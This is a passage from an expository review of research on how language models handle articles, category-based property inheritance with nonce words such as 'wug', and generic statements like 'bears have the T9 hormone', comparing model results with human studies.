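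The models were nearly perfect at avoiding "the dog" when nobody owned one, but had more trouble when both men did. A model should assign "The dog is very cute" a higher probability after the context in which only John owns a dog than after the one in which both men do. People's ratings fit this pattern 75% of the time, but the only model that did better than chance was Llama 3 70B, the largest of Meta's newer models in the test.

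Zhu and Frank thought the models were failing to register that the second "a dog" was a different dog. When they changed the context to "John owns a dog and Mark owns a different dog", the models' accuracy rose. This is good evidence for their explanation, because a model that did not know "the dog" requires a single dog should not have improved. The models also did better when the dog had been mentioned more recently. People showed the same preference, but it misled them less often.

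Those models date from 2023 and 2024. A later study, *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used harder sentences. "He dreamed of the harvest" can follow "A farmer worked in the field" but not "Every farmer worked in the field", because "he" would then have no single farmer to refer to. The Llama models preferred the correct version about 75% of the time, and people almost always did.

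The results for negation were less clear. All the models found "It was away on the meadow" more probable after "The farmer owned a cow" than after "The farmer didn't own a cow". But "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" also means that there is a cow, and three of the six models had trouble with it. When the researchers added "In fact" to the start of the continuation, most of the models improved on the double negative, but all of them now found the continuation more probable after "The farmer didn't own a cow" than after "The farmer owned a cow". Adding "In fact" hardly changed people's choices.

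Zhu and colleagues concluded that models rely on particular words where people rely on the structure of the sentence. The "in fact" result is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because the score appears to cover the whole continuation, including "in fact" itself, which is more likely after a denial. Sentences with "or" are better evidence. "There was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" means the same with "either" at the front, but the models strongly preferred the version with "either", and without it they were near chance on one of the comparisons.

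All six models were fairly small or old. The researchers could not test the leading models because the companies that run them do not provide the probabilities the test needs. So these results show that a model can learn a good deal about articles from text and still be unreliable, but they are a poor guide to today's best models.

### Choosing between "a" and "the"

A learner who has learned a noun from one sentence should be able to use it with either article, and models can do this. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) gives the example of a model that wrote "a coarse keratin", though "keratin" had never followed "a" in its training text.

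*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) tested both this ability and whether models choose the article that suits the conversation. The researchers used recordings of 12 children aged two to three talking with their mothers. Wherever a child had said "a" or "the" before a noun, they hid the article and calculated the probability that each of 45 models assigned to "a" and to "the", given the conversation up to that point.

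Vázquez Martínez and Yang first measured overlap, the share of nouns that a speaker uses with both articles. The children's overlap was about 25%, close to the 24% or so that they calculated for a child who could freely combine articles and nouns. The expected figure is low because a noun that comes up once can appear with only one article, and most nouns appear more often with one article than the other. Some psychologists had taken similarly low figures to mean that children memorise phrases such as "the bathroom" whole.

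For a model, the probability that a noun appears with both articles is

$$1 - \prod_i p_i - \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of "the" at the noun's *i*-th appearance. If a noun appears twice and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 each time, the result is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04, or 0.32. Thirty of the 45 models had about the overlap that free combination predicts. Some of these had learned from only 10 million words, roughly what a child of that age has heard.

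The other measure was how often a speaker changes the article when repeating a noun that the other person has just used. A child whose mother says "I'll make you a gate" replies "Found a gate", keeping the article. Another, asked whether he has ever had an itch, changes it and says "That's the itch over there." Adults talking to each other changed the article 21.5% of the time, and the children 22.6%. The models trained on about 10 million words that did well on overlap changed it around 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They had learned that "a" and "the" both go with nouns, but much less about when a thing counts as already mentioned.

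Only two models, trained on 100 million and 30 billion words, matched people on both measures. That count is weak evidence, because a model passed if it did not differ significantly from a sample of only 12 children, and one model passed with a rate of 23.9% while another failed with 24.7%. The gap between those models and the ones at 43% is more important. The researchers did not test any model with a billion or more weights, so today's chatbots may well choose articles as people do.

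### Which attributes grammar can carry

When a listener knows what function words mean, they can get quite a lot from them about a thing they have never heard of:

| Phrase | What a listener can conclude |
|---|---|
| a wug | Wugs can be counted, and this one is probably new to the conversation |
| too much wug | Wug is a substance, or the speaker is treating it as one |
| the wugs | There are several, and the listener should know which |
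| another wug | At least one wug has already come up |
| inside the wug | A wug has an inside |
| during the wug | A wug is an event or a period of time |

Even these conclusions depend on how the speaker presents the thing. "A lamb" can refer to a live animal and "some lamb" to its meat. English speakers say "two chairs" but not "two furnitures", although pieces of furniture can be counted. Function words also don't always settle whether a sentence is about an individual or a kind. "The wug is asleep" is about one wug, while "The wug is extinct" is about the kind, and the sentences differ only in a content word.

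Function words can also relate statements to one another. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) points out that anyone can recognize the contradiction in "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what either invented word means, though the contradiction doesn't reveal what flugging is.

A reader can't learn an animal's colour or habitat from function words alone. "The brown wug lives in forests" and "The white wug lives in deserts" have the same function words, word order and endings, so a reader who doesn't understand "brown", "white", "forests" or "deserts" can't tell the forest animal from the desert one. The same is true of any attribute that a speaker could change by swapping one content word for another of the same type.

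When models made mistakes with the blanked-out passages, they mostly got the broad topic right and the details wrong. The law passage was about labels on hearing aids, for example, and the models wrote about cigarettes. They got the broad topic because even a few sentences of legal English have a distinctive grammar, and the models had learned from a great deal of it. A model given an encyclopaedia entry on the wug with the content words blanked out could perhaps work out in the same way that a wug is an animal and that one of the sentences is about where it lives, but it would have to guess the place.

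## "A wug is a dog": inferring attributes from category membership

A reader can learn what a wug looks like or where it lives from a sentence with one familiar noun, but not from function words alone. Someone who hears "A wug is a dog" can infer that wugs bark, breathe, have four legs and feed their young on milk. This kind of inference is called property inheritance, and it probably also gives blind adults much of their knowledge of how animals look.

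Naming an unfamiliar thing's category is the most efficient way to convey its attributes, because the five words "a wug is a dog" let the listener apply everything they know about dogs to wugs. But the listener must already know about dogs, and learns nothing about how wugs differ from other dogs. When the speaker mentions several unfamiliar things at once, the listener also has to keep track of which category each one belongs to, and language models have had the most trouble with this.

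### Where text states category links

Writers often link a thing to its category in passing. One encyclopaedia-style sentence describes "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang" as plucked. Most readers won't have heard of a ndang, but they can infer that it is a kind of bow lute and is therefore plucked.

The example comes from the computer scientist Marti Hearst. In *Automatic acquisition of hyponyms from large text corpora* (1992), she described a program that collects such pairs by searching ordinary text for a few fixed phrases. (A hyponym is the narrower word of a pair, as "dog" is to "animal".) She looked for phrases that are easy to recognise and common in many kinds of writing, and used the results to extend and check a large thesaurus that people had compiled by hand. Researchers still use these phrases, now called Hearst patterns. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025)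 lists several, which look like this with a nonce word:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Xs such as Ys | fruits such as wugs |
| Ys and other Xs | wugs and other fruits |
| Ys or other Xs | wugs or other fruits |
| a Y is a kind of X | a wug is a kind of fruit |

Parents use "is a kind of" with small children. "For example", one of the connectives Brubaker and colleagues tested, can signal the same link between two statements.

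Hearst wrote that her patterns "indisputably" indicate the relation, which is a little too strong. In "presents for children such as dolls", a program that links "dolls" to the nearest noun would wrongly classify dolls as children. Readers avoid this mistake because they know what dolls are. But if they don't know what wugs are, "presents for children such as wugs" could mean that wugs are a kind of child.

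Text can also convey a category without naming it. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, trained models on text in which some invented things had more properties in common than others, but no sentence put them in categories. The prompt then listed new properties of these things. The models expected a thing to share its closest relative's new property more than those of distant relatives. When the prompt implied a different grouping from the training text, the models followed the prompt after enough examples.

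### The COMPS test

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) introduced the test of property inheritance that most later work on language models starts from. The test consists of minimal pairs such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", and a model is right if it assigns "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin".

The facts came from an earlier study in which 123 people listed properties of everyday things. Because of reporting bias, they listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. Misra and colleagues built 49,280 pairs from a version with such gaps filled in by hand, which covers 521 things and 3,645 properties.

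Most of the wrong answers were similar to the right one, because telling a zebra from a teapot takes little knowledge. For the property of having stripes, the alternatives to the zebra were a horse (its nearest neighbour in a standard classification), a deer (which shares many of its properties), a giraffe (whose name appears in similar contexts) and a bat, picked at random. The 22 models, with between 11 million and 6 billion weights, did well when the alternative was random, but scored as much as 25 points lower when it was similar. The largest, GPT-J, chose the right answer over all four alternatives for a given property 53% of the time. Guessing would do so 6.25% of the time (one half multiplied by itself four times).

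Misra and colleagues then introduced nonce words, using only the animals:

| Version | Sentence | Choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar animals | A ___ can fly. | robin or penguin | 67.1% |
| One nonce word | A wug is a ___. Therefore, a wug can fly. | robin or penguin | 68.9% |
| Distractor before | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a ___ can fly. | wug or dax | 59.2% |
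| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a ___ can fly. | wug or dax | 47.2% |

The models did as well with one nonce word as with familiar animals, which looks like successful inheritance. But when a second creature, the distractor, came between the wug's introduction and the conclusion, they did no better than chance, which was 50% throughout.

### Passing by word association

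A model can pass the version with one nonce word without connecting the wug to anything. "Fly" is more likely to appear in a text that mentions robins than in one that mentions penguins. A model that had learned only this association would give "can fly" a higher probability after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" than after the same prompt with "penguin", even if the first sentence were gibberish apart from the bird's name.

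The distractor removes this help because both sentences the model compares now mention a robin and a penguin, so the association between "robin" and "fly" favours neither. To choose correctly, the model has to link the wug to the robin and the dax to the penguin.

GPT-J's scores for "has hooves" show the difference. The scores are log probabilities, so a score closer to zero means the model assigned the phrase a higher probability.

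| What came before | Score for the horse | Score for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.83 | −4.96 |
| One nonce word, a horse or a dog | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| The wug is a dog, then the fep is a horse | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| The fep is a horse, then the wug is a dog | −3.62 | −3.09 |

With one creature in the prompt, GPT-J favoured hooves for the horse about as strongly as it did with the real words. With two creatures, this preference disappeared, and when the dog came last, GPT-J favoured hooves for the dog.

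This pattern extended beyond one item. On the properties it got right with familiar animals, GPT-J scored 26 points below chance when the distractor came in between, because it mostly gave the property to whichever creature the prompt had mentioned last. Among the models that predict the next word, this problem got worse with size. The models that fill in hidden words also did badly with distractors, but the distractor's position made no consistent difference to them.

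On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored about 90% with one nonce word but below chance when the distractor came in between. Versions trained further on computer code and on people's demonstrations did no better overall. So a very high score on the easier version was little evidence that a model could keep two unfamiliar things apart.

The choice of words doesn't explain the failure. When Misra and colleagues replaced "wug" and the other nonce words with random strings such as "kifosa", the models made the same choice 80% of the time. When they changed "is a" to "is a type of", the models made the same choice 90% of the time. Models given one nonce word also passed 41% of the items they had failed with familiar animals, which Misra and colleagues took as a sign of spurious success. That evidence is weaker, since a model that guessed would pass half of them.

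A better objection is that the models were never told what the task was. Psychologists give their participants instructions and practice items, and Andrew Lampinen had argued that models should get the same before anyone concludes that they lack an ability. Misra and colleagues also had no human scores to compare with the models', so they could not say how well people would do with the distractors present.

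### What examples and instructions changed

In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) repeated the distractor test on 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. The prompts contained up to six solved examples, with and without instructions. The animals, properties and nonce words in the examples never appeared in the test items, so the models could not copy an answer.

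However, a model can learn the wrong pattern from solved examples. If the wug always comes before the dax and is always the right answer, the model might learn to pick the creature mentioned first. To test for this, the researchers used some prompts in which the right answer was always the first creature and others in which it was always the more recent one. They then tested each model on items that fitted the pattern and on items that reversed it. A model that had learned only a position would do well only on the items that fitted, while a model that had worked out which creature was the beaver would do well on both.

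Without examples, models that had learned only to predict text were at chance on average, and instructions didn't help. With examples they improved steadily, until they did about as well as with familiar animals. They also mostly did well on the reversed items, although Llama-2-13b and OLMo-7B sometimes followed position when they had no instructions.

The researchers then asked for the same inference as a question. After learning that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, the model had to say which one has a flat tail. Many of the models now relied on position. The effect was strongest in GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7b, Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B, some of which fell below chance on reversed items. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B sometimes favoured one position but stayed above chance overall, close to their scores with familiar animals.

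Misra and colleagues had expected the question version to be harder. In the original version, the model predicts a property, such as "has a flat tail", which has no position in the list of creatures. In the question version, the model has to output a name, and "the name that came first" is an easy rule to follow. The facts and the inference are the same in both versions, so the result makes it hard to credit the models with one general ability to inherit properties.

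The four models further trained to follow instructions were consistently above chance on both versions. One of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, still favoured the first creature in the question version after six examples in which the right answer was always the more recent one.

A model can find the wug's category by its place in the prompt and still be right. The models that failed in 2024 were choosing a place regardless of which animal the question was about. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on questions like "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and the foods they love. The researchers took a model's internal activity from one prompt, inserted it while the model processed another, and checked which answer it gave. The models looked up the pair partly by its place in the list, such as "the second one", and partly by the words themselves. With 20 pairs, place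 determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle.

### Robins inherit more than penguins

COMPS treats inheritance as all or nothing, but people don't. In psychologist Steven Sloman's 1998 experiments, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people may judge how similar the two categories are instead of consulting a stored classification.

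Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, looked for the same effect in four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They reversed the COMPS arrangement by using familiar categories and an invented property, in questions like "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The correct answer was "Yes" for members of the category and "No" for everything else. Half of the non-members resembled the category. By one measure based on people's judgments of which objects go together, a bee is more like the typical bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

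The models answered 79 to 90% of the questions correctly. They mostly answered "No" when the two halves of the question named different invented properties, so they weren't just reacting to the pair of nouns. They gave "Yes" a higher probability when the two things were more similar, but category membership mattered more than similarity. On average, the models favoured "Yes" even for atypical members and "No" even for similar non-members, except that Llama 3 favoured "Yes" for similar non-members on one of the two similarity measures.

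Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the models' internal activity that carries the answer to "Is a corgi a kind of dog?" They replaced that part with the one from a different question and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. It did 80 to 85% of the time for ordinary pairs, but only 63 to 67% of the time for pairs in which similarity and membership conflicted, like bird and penguin or bird and bee. With the other measure of similarity, the drop was only 3 to 5 points. The models don't seem to store membership separately from resemblance.

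Some of this is sensible, because "Birds are daxable" doesn't mean that every bird is, and penguins lack several traits that birds usually have. Extending the property to bees is harder to defend, but Sloman never asked people about things outside the category, so it isn't known whether they would do the same.

The choice of category affects how strongly a wug's attributes can be inferred. "A wug is a bird" and "a wug is a robin" both imply that the wug is a bird, but a model, like a person, will probably infer more strongly that the second wug has the attributes of birds.

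### Does the failure persist?

Researchers still use COMPS to test small models. *Baby Scale* (2026), for example, uses it to test models trained on the language that individual children heard, leaving out items with words that don't appear in the children's recordings.

The best evidence on larger recent models comes from a different test. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave nine models conversations about chains and trees of invented kinds. In a simplified example, daxes are made of titanium, and wugs and feps are kinds of dax. When asked whether wugs are made of titanium, the model should answer "yes". The answer should stay the same after the next message says that feps are not made of titanium, but change to "no" after the following message says that wugs aren't either.

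The message about feps is a distractor like the one in COMPS, since it concerns a neighbouring kind. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly changed its answer after more than a third of such irrelevant messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. This suggests that strong recent models no longer give one unfamiliar thing the attributes of another just because the prompt mentions both.

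The models still made mistakes when the hierarchy was large. Choosing among "yes", "no" and "unknown", GPT-5.1 was right 93 to 97% of the time for small hierarchies and 70 to 80% for large ones. Its accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower when a new message should have overturned its answer than when the message supported it. Models that reason in writing before answering did much better. GPT-5-mini was right on all the supporting messages and 99.7% of the overturning ones. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between the two kinds of message was 30 points when it answered directly and 7 when it reasoned first.

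*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) found that complexity has a similar effect on the opposite inference, from facts about individual things to a general rule about their kind. The models were accurate when the tree of invented categories was shallow and a single rule explained the facts, but much less accurate when the tree was complex and several rules were needed.

*DERELAB* differs from COMPS in that its prompts state the property of the broader kind, whereas in COMPS the model has to recall that robins fly. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) found that models can have such knowledge and fail to use it. They compared seven text-only models with image-and-text versions made by training each one further. Both kinds of model did well when asked directly whether a cat is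 a feline or a vehicle, and in most pairs the two did about equally well. Qin and colleagues then gave the models written descriptions of scenes and asked yes-or-no questions that replaced a word in the description with a broader one, such as "animal" for "dog".

In six of the seven pairs, the model trained on images did better, although the test included no pictures. Without the descriptions, most of the image-trained models were not far above chance, so they hadn't memorised the answers. Analysis of the models' internal activity showed that both kinds organised their categories in almost the same way. The researchers concluded that training on images had mostly improved how the models use what they know about categories.

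A model can also recognise an invented word's category without applying that category's properties to the word. When Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly, it put 19 of 20 invented adjectives like "asneld" in the same class as "asleep", but it usually accepted phrases like "the asneld cat".

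## "All bears", "bears" and "some bears": how far a stated attribute extends

"A wug is a dog" lets a listener infer what wugs are like from what they know about dogs. A speaker can also state an attribute, as in "Wugs have manes", and the listener has to decide which wugs have one. After "All wugs have manes", they should expect a mane on any wug. After "Some wugs have manes", they have little reason to expect one on a particular wug. "Wugs have manes" has no word for quantity, so it is less clear what the listener should expect.

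"Wugs have manes" is a generic, a statement about a kind with no quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some". Generics are common in writing and in talk to young children, so a learner probably learns much about unfamiliar kinds from generics.

### What a generic tells the listener

English speakers can express a generic in several ways, such as "Potatoes contain vitamin C", "A potato contains vitamin C" and "The potato contains vitamin C" (Kirkpatrick and Sterken 2025, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, English reserves none of these forms for generics. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is about mosquitoes as a kind, but "Mosquitoes are torturing me" is about a few particular insects, and the listener can only work out which is meant from the rest of the sentence. No known language has a word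 or ending just for generics.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie proposes that generics express the mind's default way of generalising. If so, speakers would need words like "all" and "some" to signal that they mean something other than the default, but no word for the default itself. Children's speech fits this proposal, since they use generics before they use sentences with "all", although logicians find "all" much easier to define. But children may start with generics simply because they hear so many of them.

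Generics tolerate exceptions, and no fixed proportion of exceptions makes one false:

| Generic | Which members have the attribute | Do people accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ravens are black | All but a few albinos | Yes |
| Lions have manes | Adult males | Yes |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | A small minority | Yes |
| Lions are male | About half | No |
| Canadians are right-handed | Most | No |

More lions are male than have manes, yet people accept only the sentence about manes. In 2022, Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues proposed that people weigh how common an attribute is against how well it sets the kind apart. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, give the rule that Ryu's group fitted to people's ratings of generics like "Ducks lay eggs":

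$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C)$$

*A* is how acceptable the sentence is, from −3 to 3. *P* is prevalence, which people rated from 0 to 100 by judging how likely a given duck is to lay eggs. *C* is cue validity, which they rated from −3 to 3 by judging how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck. At a prevalence of 20, the rule gives −1.01 (a rejection) if the attribute doesn't help identify an animal's kind (*C* = 0) and 0.91 (a mild acceptance) if it is a strong clue (*C* = 2). At a prevalence of 90, the sentence is acceptable in both cases.

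The rule explains only 55% of the variation in people's ratings, but it shows why a generic about an unfamiliar kind is hard to interpret. "Wugs have manes" would be reasonable to say if nearly every wug had a mane, or if only a minority did and few other animals had manes. A listener who has never seen a wug can't tell which is the case.

### Children, adults and two models

Still, people draw fairly consistent conclusions from generics. In *Children's Use of Generics in Inductive Inferences*, Gelman, Star and Flukes (2002) told preschool children and adults something new about a kind of animal, using "all bears", "bears" or "some bears". They then tested whether participants would expect it of a bear they had not met before. Adults and children aged four and over extended the attribute most after "all", less after the generic and least after "some", so they did not treat "bears" as meaning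 either "all bears" or "some bears". Gelman and colleagues also found that children and adults interpret generics somewhat differently.

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment on language models. The original used pictures of animals, so they chose ten models that process images as well as text, with about 2 to 8 billion weights. They gave the models two pretests, as Gelman's group had done with children, because a model that can't recognise a bear or doesn't know what "all" means could fail the main test for reasons unrelated to generics.

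The pretest on pictures covered 1,222 kinds of thing, with five photographs of each. For each photograph, the model had to identify the correct kind, such as an aardvark, and reject three others, one of them chosen for looking similar. A model passed on a kind only if it answered all 20 questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in a million tries. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did best, passing on 66% of the kinds. LLaVA-1.5 passed on 15%, because it usually answered "Yes" when asked about the similar thing.

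The other pretest checked whether models understood "all" and "some". For example, a model might read that 12 of 20 blocks were red and 8 were blue, and then be asked whether all or some of them were red. Other questions used pictures. When every block was red, many models wrongly answered "No" when asked whether all of them were, though they did well when "No" was the right answer. Only Qwen3-VL 4B and Qwen3-VL 8B were almost perfect throughout. Both had also done well on the pictures, so Padmanabhan and colleagues used these two in the main experiment, with 100 kinds for which both models had passed.

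Each model was told, for example, that all bears have the T9 hormone, that bears have it, or that some bears have it. It was then asked whether "this bear" had it, with a photograph, or whether "my bear" had it, without one. All ten attributes were invented, and some were nonce words like "daxable". The score was the probability of "Yes" rescaled against that of "No", counting each word with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. A model might answer "Yes" after both "all bears" and "bears" but be less certain after "bears", and the score can detect that difference.

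With and without pictures, both models gave "Yes" the highest average probability after "all", a lower one after the generic and the lowest after "some". These differences were clearest for animals, and the probability was higher after generics about animals than after generics about inanimate kinds. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that people mostly use generics about animals, so the models may have learned to treat those generics as stronger. They know of no experiment that tested people on inanimate kinds in the same way.

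The pretests make this result easier to trust, but they left only two of the ten models for the main test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat generics roughly as people do, but not that most models do. The models had also learned from images, although the order was the same when the test included no images.

### Does "every" count as "all"?

The models might have learned only that the word "all" often comes before a "Yes". To examine this, Padmanabhan and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity. They added sentences with roughly the same meaning in different words:

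| Meaning | Original sentence | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | All bears are daxable | Every bear is daxable |
| The kind | Bears are daxable | A bear is daxable |
| Part of the kind | Some bears are daxable | Certain bears are daxable |

They gave Qwen3-VL 8B these sentences without any question. They recorded the activity at the end of each sentence in each of the model's 36 layers, or stages of processing, and reduced it to the two dimensions along which it varied most. The sentences were mostly mixed together in the early layers but began to separate by meaning from about layer 13. At layer 18, "every" overlapped with "all", "certain" with "some", and "a bear" with "bears". If the model had sorted the sentences by grammar, "every bear is" should have gone with "a bear is", because both are singular.

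This is decent evidence that the model represents how far a statement extends, not just which word it contains. But the researchers didn't alter this activity to check whether the model's answers changed, so the model might not use these groupings when answering whether a particular bear has the hormone. Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn that reducing activity to a few dimensions can favour some features over others.

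### Treating "bears" as "all bears"

Someone who hears "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If they then hear that Tweety is a penguin, they should drop the conclusion. Philosophers call this default reasoning, which requires treating the generic "Birds fly" as a rule with exceptions.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on inferences from general statements such as "Birds fly". The best, Claude 3 Opus, was right 96.5% of the time on the 15 kinds of inference that experts agree about, while several models were close to the 50% expected by chance. Replacing familiar kinds with invented ones, as in "Zarpies live in the ocean", hardly changed the models' answers, so they were mostly relying on the form of the argument rather than their knowledge of the animals. On average, the models also did well at dropping the conclusion that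 a particular bird flies when told that it doesn't.

But the same models had trouble telling a reasonable conclusion from a certain one. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether a conclusion like "Chuck is cute" can reasonably be inferred from two statements, or whether it follows deductively, meaning that it must be true if the statements are:

| Statements | Question | Right answer | Share of "Yes" answers |
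|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Can we reasonably infer it? | Yes | 80% |
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it follow deductively? | No | 75% |
| All cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it follow deductively? | Yes | 75% |

On average, the models were as likely to answer that the conclusion followed deductively from "cats" as from "all cats". In three other kinds of inference, the gap was less than five percentage points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken concluded that most of the models either treat generics as universal statements or don't understand the difference between the two questions.

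The researchers drew this conclusion from eight kinds of inference, but four of them are poor tests. One begins with "Heavy blocks are located on the table" and then mentions a heavy block that is not on the table. If the first statement said "all heavy blocks", the two would contradict each other, so it isn't clear what a sensible model should answer. The "Chuck" items don't have this problem, and their result is hard to dismiss. But "deductively" is a technical word, and the researchers compared the models with experts, not with ordinary people, who also confuse general statements with statements about "all". Leslie and colleagues found in 2011 that people will often accept "All ducks lay eggs".

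Asking the models to write out their reasoning first usually lowered their accuracy, by 11 points on average among those that had scored above 75%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found some in which the model had treated an exception as proof that the generic was false. These were ordinary chat models prompted to reason step by step, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason.

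Padmanabhan and colleagues' results don't contradict these, because a model can be a little less sure of "Yes" after "bears" than after "all bears" and still answer "Yes" to both. Earlier, *Quantifying Generalizations* (2024) reported that models were not strongly sensitive to quantifiers, although putting a generic in the prompt did change their answers.

Recent chatbots may also extend generics too far. Peters, Bertazzoli and DeJesus (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked laypeople, scientists and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, to interpret scientific generics like "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged such statements more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. Nobody can say exactly how far such a sentence should extend, but scientists know how narrow the studies behind it often are. Someone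 who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug could easily come away with too broad a claim.

### Is there a hidden quantifier?

Some generics can be explained as containing an unspoken "most" or "generally", but not all, since "Books are paperbacks" is false while "Books are usually paperbacks" is true. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024), Gustavo Cilleruelo and colleagues used language models to estimate the unspoken quantity by putting different quantifiers in front of a generic and checking which one made the rest of the sentence most probable.

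Abassy and colleagues repeated this with six models of 7 to 9 billion weights, which chose between "all", "most", "some" and no quantifier. Every model chose "all" most often. The choice also followed prevalence, from "all" for the most common attributes to "some" for the rarest. The models chose the plain generic for only 2 to 24% of the sentences, depending on the model and the set of sentences. So a model's probabilities reflect how common an attribute is, even when the sentence doesn't mention its prevalence.

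However, the generic itself may not state a quantity. In *Generics are not quantificational*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of natural generics with sentences that contain quantifiers. The models' probabilities reflected many known facts about what quantifiers mean, but generics behaved differently from their supposed quantified equivalents. They argue that generics don't encode quantity at all. But a difference in probabilities may not show a difference in meaning, because words with similar meanings, such as "buy" and "purchase", also appear in different kinds of sentences. If they are right, a listener who hears "Wugs have manes" has to use other knowledge, such as beliefs about animals, to estimate how many wugs have one.

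### Having wings and carrying passengers

People also distinguish among the generics they accept. They accept both "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes carry passengers", but having wings is part of what it is to be an airplane, so an airplane without wings calls for an explanation in a way that an empty one does not. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada calls attributes like having wings principled and attributes like carrying passengers statistical.

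Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, measured the difference between principled and statistical attributes by adding a "because" clause. They had 84 people rate how true 208 generics were, from −3 to 3. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" scored 2.6. "Airplanes have passengers" scored 1.8, but only 0.6 with the "because" clause. After the researchers accounted for how common each attribute was, the "because" ratings still separated principled attributes from statistical ones almost as well as before.

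Prasada has argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association. "Airplanes have wings" and "Airplanes carry passengers" have the same grammar, so the sentences don't mark the difference. A learner that only forms associations can track how often two things go together, but an attribute can be very common without being principled. Prasada concludes that the distinction must come from the mind, perhaps from an innate mechanism for thinking about kinds, and has suggested that an associative system could not even represent it. Haward and colleagues (2018), including Prasada, also hold that people can't learn it by association. In *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, Haward and colleagues (2021) treat a related distinction, between what is true of a kind and what merely happens to be true of some members, as part of every concept of a kind.

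Language models are a good test of the argument because they learn by predicting words. Hu and colleagues began with six small models, the largest with about 125 million weights. For each kind and attribute, such as "airplanes" and "have wings", they measured how close the model's two vectors were. All six models put principled attributes closer to their kinds than statistical ones. But the difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for prevalence, so these models had mostly learned which attributes are common.

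The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same rating questions as people, including the ones with "because". They then tested whether the ratings separated the two kinds of attribute after accounting for prevalence, using a *t* value (the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty). Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 was just above that at 2.05, while GPT-4 reached 5.18. GPT-4's ratings also correlated better with people's on individual kinds (0.61, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 at best for the small models).

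The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fair, because both answered the same questions. Comparing them with the small models is unfair, because the small models were tested by measuring distances between vectors, which may miss knowledge that direct questions would reveal. GPT-4 is also an imperfect example of learning from language alone, because OpenAI trained it further on people's judgments of its answers and has not published its training data, which could include papers on this distinction.

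How much this weakens Prasada's argument depends on what "association" means. If it means everything a network learns by predicting text, then GPT-4 is a counterexample to the claim that association can't produce the distinction. If it means only counting which words occur together, the claim may well be true, and the small models' results are consistent with it. But that wouldn't show that the distinction is innate, because a learner could do more than count.

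The argument is weakest where it moves from the grammar of generics to language as a whole. The two sentences about airplanes look alike, but people also write that an airplane crashed after losing a wing, and that another flew home empty. A learner could use such sentences to work out which attribute matters more. Hu and colleagues leave open where in language the information is, and think it rather unlikely that people learn the distinction as GPT-4 did. Their result is strong evidence that text contains enough to learn the distinction from, but only weak evidence about how children learn it.

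### Newer models on the same distinction

Hu's group first presented this work in 2024, using models that are now old. Abassy and colleagues tested twelve more recent ones, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 84 sentences from Prasada's research. They asked the models whether each attribute was characteristic of the kind, explaining that this meant the kind is disposed to have it even if some members lack it. All twelve models rated principled attributes higher than other attributes.

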